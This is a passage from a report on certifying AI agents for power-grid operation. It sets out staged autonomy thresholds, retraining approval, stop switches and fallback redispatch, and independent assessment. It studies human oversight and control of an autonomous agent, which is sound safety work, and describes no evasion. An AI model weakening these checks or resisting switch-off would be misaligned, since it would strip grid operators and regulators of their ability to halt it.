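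### Six stages, with a way back from each

The agent can do useful work before those three years are over. Clean time counts from the first day of shadow operation, whoever carries out the actions, as long as the version stays the same. By the earlier formula, *T* clean years give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*T* dangerous proposals a year. If the check misses one in 100 and operators catch a share *c* of what it misses, the function meets its target of one loss of supply in 100 years when

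(3 / *T*) × 0.01 × (1 − *c*) ≤ 0.01, so *c* ≥ 1 − *T* / 3

After one clean year, operators have to catch two thirds of the dangerous actions that get past the check. The required share falls to half after 18 months, a third after two years and zero after three. The formula covers only wrong actions and assumes that the policy, the check and the operators fail independently.

The table below sets this out as a plan, and all its thresholds and durations are illustrative. A "dangerous proposal" counts even if the check blocks it, and the planted errors are ones that the check would miss.

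| Stage | Entry test | Minimum duration | Measure to watch | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline study | Specification and hazard analysis complete | 6 months | Dangerous proposals per simulated year; cost against the conventional baseline | No clear gain over the baseline: stop the project |
| Shadow operation | Three clean simulated years on unseen scenarios; 300 planted actions blocked | 12 months, to cover every season | Dangerous proposals on live data | Two in a year: offline study |
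| Recommendation | 12 clean months; operators catch 8 of 8 planted errors | 6 months | Planted errors caught; good proposals refused | One dangerous proposal: shadow operation |
| Action after confirmation | 18 clean months; 5 of 5 planted errors caught | 6 months | Time to confirm; approvals given without opening the details | One dangerous proposal: recommendation |
| Action unless vetoed | 24 clean months; 3 of 3 planted errors caught within two minutes; a stop halfway leaves the grid secure | 12 months | Time from fault to completed action | One dangerous proposal: recommendation. One action later than six minutes: confirmation |
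| Action alone within the envelope | 36 clean months; check has its own measurements; outside assessor agrees | No end date; yearly review | Blocked and missed actions; hours outside the envelope | One dangerous proposal before 4.7 years have passed: confirmation |

The same formula explains why a dangerous proposal would return the system to the recommendation stage. One such proposal in two years raises the upper bound on their rate from 1.5 to about 2.4 a year, so operators would have to catch 58% of those the check misses. Only the recommendation stage requires operators to catch that large a share. The company should fix the rules for moving between stages in advance, because extending a test after a disappointing result weakens the statistical evidence.

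The veto is the weakest step, because even a third may be too much to expect of an operator with two minutes. If operators fail that test, the company should keep the agent at the confirmation stage until it has three clean years. The veto stage would still be useful for finding slow switches and broken alarms, but the company could not rely on it in the safety calculation.

The company can raise the agent's level of authority from shadow operation onwards without changing the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) takes an agent trained for full autonomy and places it in a support tool. When the tool predicts an overload, the agent searches for remedies and the operator confirms one.

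Stiasny and colleagues would stop before the last two stages because they want qualified staff to keep the final decision. Curative actions may leave no time for staff to decide, so one compromise is to keep the final stage very narrow. In *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, RTE gives a local controller authority over a battery and nearby power plants, and the controller sends them orders every five seconds. It has no forecast and takes no preventive action, and a separate scheduler above it handles the N-1 analysis. A company could similarly let the agent in case A respond alone to listed faults while an operator still confirms its plans for the evening.

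### Why case B may move first

Stiasny and colleagues recommend starting where people can easily verify the output or errors do little harm. They consider a supply failure in a very small low-voltage area comparable to an excavator cutting a cable, as long as the company can restore supply quickly. Case B fits this description when limited to a single street, and each charger can fall back on a limit stored in its memory.

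Evidence also accumulates faster. Controllers on 1,000 transformers that each act on 40 winter evenings produce 40,000 trials, while Case A might see 100 congestion events in the same winter. If none of the 40,000 trials fails, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 13,000. But a bad update or a wrong forecast can affect every controller at once, and for such faults the company has only 40 trials, one per evening. If no such fault occurs all winter, the company can be 95% confident only that they affect fewer than one evening in 13.

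Poor measurement is a more basic obstacle. A distribution company that doesn't measure the load on a transformer can't tell whether the controller relieved it, and a winter without recorded failures may only mean that failures went undetected. Xia's experiment also showed that checks based on data from customers' own equipment can be badly wrong. The company should install transformer meters that don't depend on the controller before giving the controller any authority.

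Households also have more at stake than the small size of each action suggests. A power station is paid for redispatch and has staff who can dispute an order, while a nurse whose car hasn't charged may miss a night shift. Starting with volunteers avoids imposing the trial on anyone, though volunteers may have more flexible habits than their neighbours. The company could expand from ten transformers to 100 and then 1,000, with a new entry test each time, because the damage from a shared fault grows with the number of controllers.

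### When the grid, the market or the policy changes

An approval covers one version of the agent on one grid under one set of rules. A new line changes how power divides among the lines. New market rules can change the conditions even if the grid and the software stay the same. Since October 2025, for example, Europe's day-ahead market has traded in quarter-hours instead of hours, so power stations have more points in the day to change their output. Retraining changes the agent itself. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that after silent changes to parameters or thresholds, an AI system may keep producing plausible output that no longer protects the grid.

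With full re-approval, the company repeats every stage after a change. The simulations take little effort to repeat, but the company must also restart the three clean years on live data, so one that retrained its agent every year would never reach the final stage. Full re-approval suits large changes, such as a new reward function or an eleventh substation.

Changes can be made faster if their type is approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the future changes, how it will test them and what their effects might be. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For case A, the plan could permit retraining on newer weather and demand data if the new version passes the assessor's hidden scenarios and a replay of three years of live data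 that the developers have not used. At 0.19 seconds per N-1 check, the replay would take one processor about 17 hours.

This approach takes more preparation, because the assessor has to judge a method for making agents as well as one agent. Small changes can also add up. If each permitted change may raise the rate of dangerous proposals by 10%, ten changes can raise it to 2.6 times the original. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the assessor first approved, rather than with the previous version.

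A frozen version, which never changes after testing, is the easiest option to assure. NCC Group considers assuring a system that keeps learning in operation likely to be infeasible in most cases, and Stiasny and colleagues also fix the model once it has passed its tests. However, a frozen agent gradually becomes outdated. If a new line changes the flows around two of the ten substations, the company may have to exclude both and pay for redispatch there. It must also retest the agent on the changed grid.

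The best starting point for case A is probably to freeze the agent and allow only a short list of pre-approved updates, such as corrected line ratings. Case B can rely more on pre-approved retraining if the company introduces each new version in batches, because a new version goes through thousands of trials in a few weeks.

Under any of these approaches, fixing a single error can create false confidence. Stiasny and colleagues argue that adjusting the model to one exceptional case isn't enough, because the tests that failed to reveal the problem stay the same. The company should add the case to the specification and the tests before it adjusts the model. It should also keep the assurance case up to date between changes. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes estimating the key figures continuously during operation,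 which for case A would include the share of dangerous actions that the check blocks.

### Taking authority back

The operator on duty must be able to switch the agent off alone, without first asking a manager or giving a reason. Switching it back on should require several people. A neighbouring operator should be able to request a stop by telephone, and the regulator should be able to order one. Some stops should be automatic. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AI4REALNET's plans for moving its assistant into real operation include alerting the operator when limited data prevents full autonomy. An agent that acts alone should also hand over to the fallback at that point.

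How quickly the fallback must work depends on grid conditions. The operator has hours on a calm afternoon, but after a fault the prepared order to cut generation must go out within seven minutes. Stopping the AI should therefore block new switching commands within seconds and automatically send the prepared order if a line is already overloaded.

Withdrawing the agent is harder if the company depends on it. With 240 MW on the three parallel lines, switching off the agent puts the grid in immediate breach of the N-1 criterion, and the operator has to order 40 MW of preventive redispatch. At the earlier estimate of €5,600 an hour, 200 such hours cost about €1.1 million. An operator who knows this may hesitate to switch the agent off. The company should set aside money for this redispatch and keep its contracts with the power stations, even in years when it hardly uses them.

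Operators also have to remain able to run the grid. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by an international association of grid engineers, warns that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how AI decisions affect operations. In the earlier example, the agent left each operator with only two or three congestion events a year. If the company switches it off for one week in four, each operator handles about eight a year. That costs roughly a quarter of the savings but tests the fallback 13 times a year. The company must keep enough staff for those weeks, so it can't count on saving much on control room staff.

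### Who should judge the case

The system operator knows its grid best and should write the assurance case, but it has a financial interest in the result. An agent that replaces 1,000 hours of the same redispatch saves €5.6 million a year. The AI Act does not correct for this conflict of interest, since it lets the provider assess its own system.

Other industries separate the roles in different ways. In British nuclear power, the company that runs the plant writes the safety case, and people independent of the project review it. The regulator, ONR, then examines selected parts and can require the company to get permission before passing agreed hold points. On European railways, a company planning a significant change must appoint an independent assessment body. Whether a change is significant depends, among other things, on the consequences of failure, how novel and complex the change is,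 and how easily the company can reverse it. By these criteria, an agent that acts alone on a transmission grid would need outside assessment, while a day-ahead recommendation tool might not.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work. While developing the aircraft, Boeing extended the authority of an automatic flight-control function called MCAS. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and an international review found that the regulator had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Letting a grid agent take actions it previously only recommended also extends its authority, so the change needs a new review even if the software is identical.

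Regulators and assessors would need time to build the skills. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists model validation and certification among the challenges the power industry still has to address. Small distribution companies could share the cost for case B. An assessor would examine a controller once, and each company would then show that its own grid and meters match the conditions the controller was assessed under.

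For case A, the regulator should set the tolerable risk and approve the last two stages, because customers bear the consequences of a blackout and have no part in the company's decision. The regulator can leave the detailed examination to an independent assessor, who must be able to run the exact version of the agent, keep scenarios hidden from the developers and publish any open defeaters. If the company and the assessor disagree about a defeater, the agent should stay at its current stage until the regulator decides.
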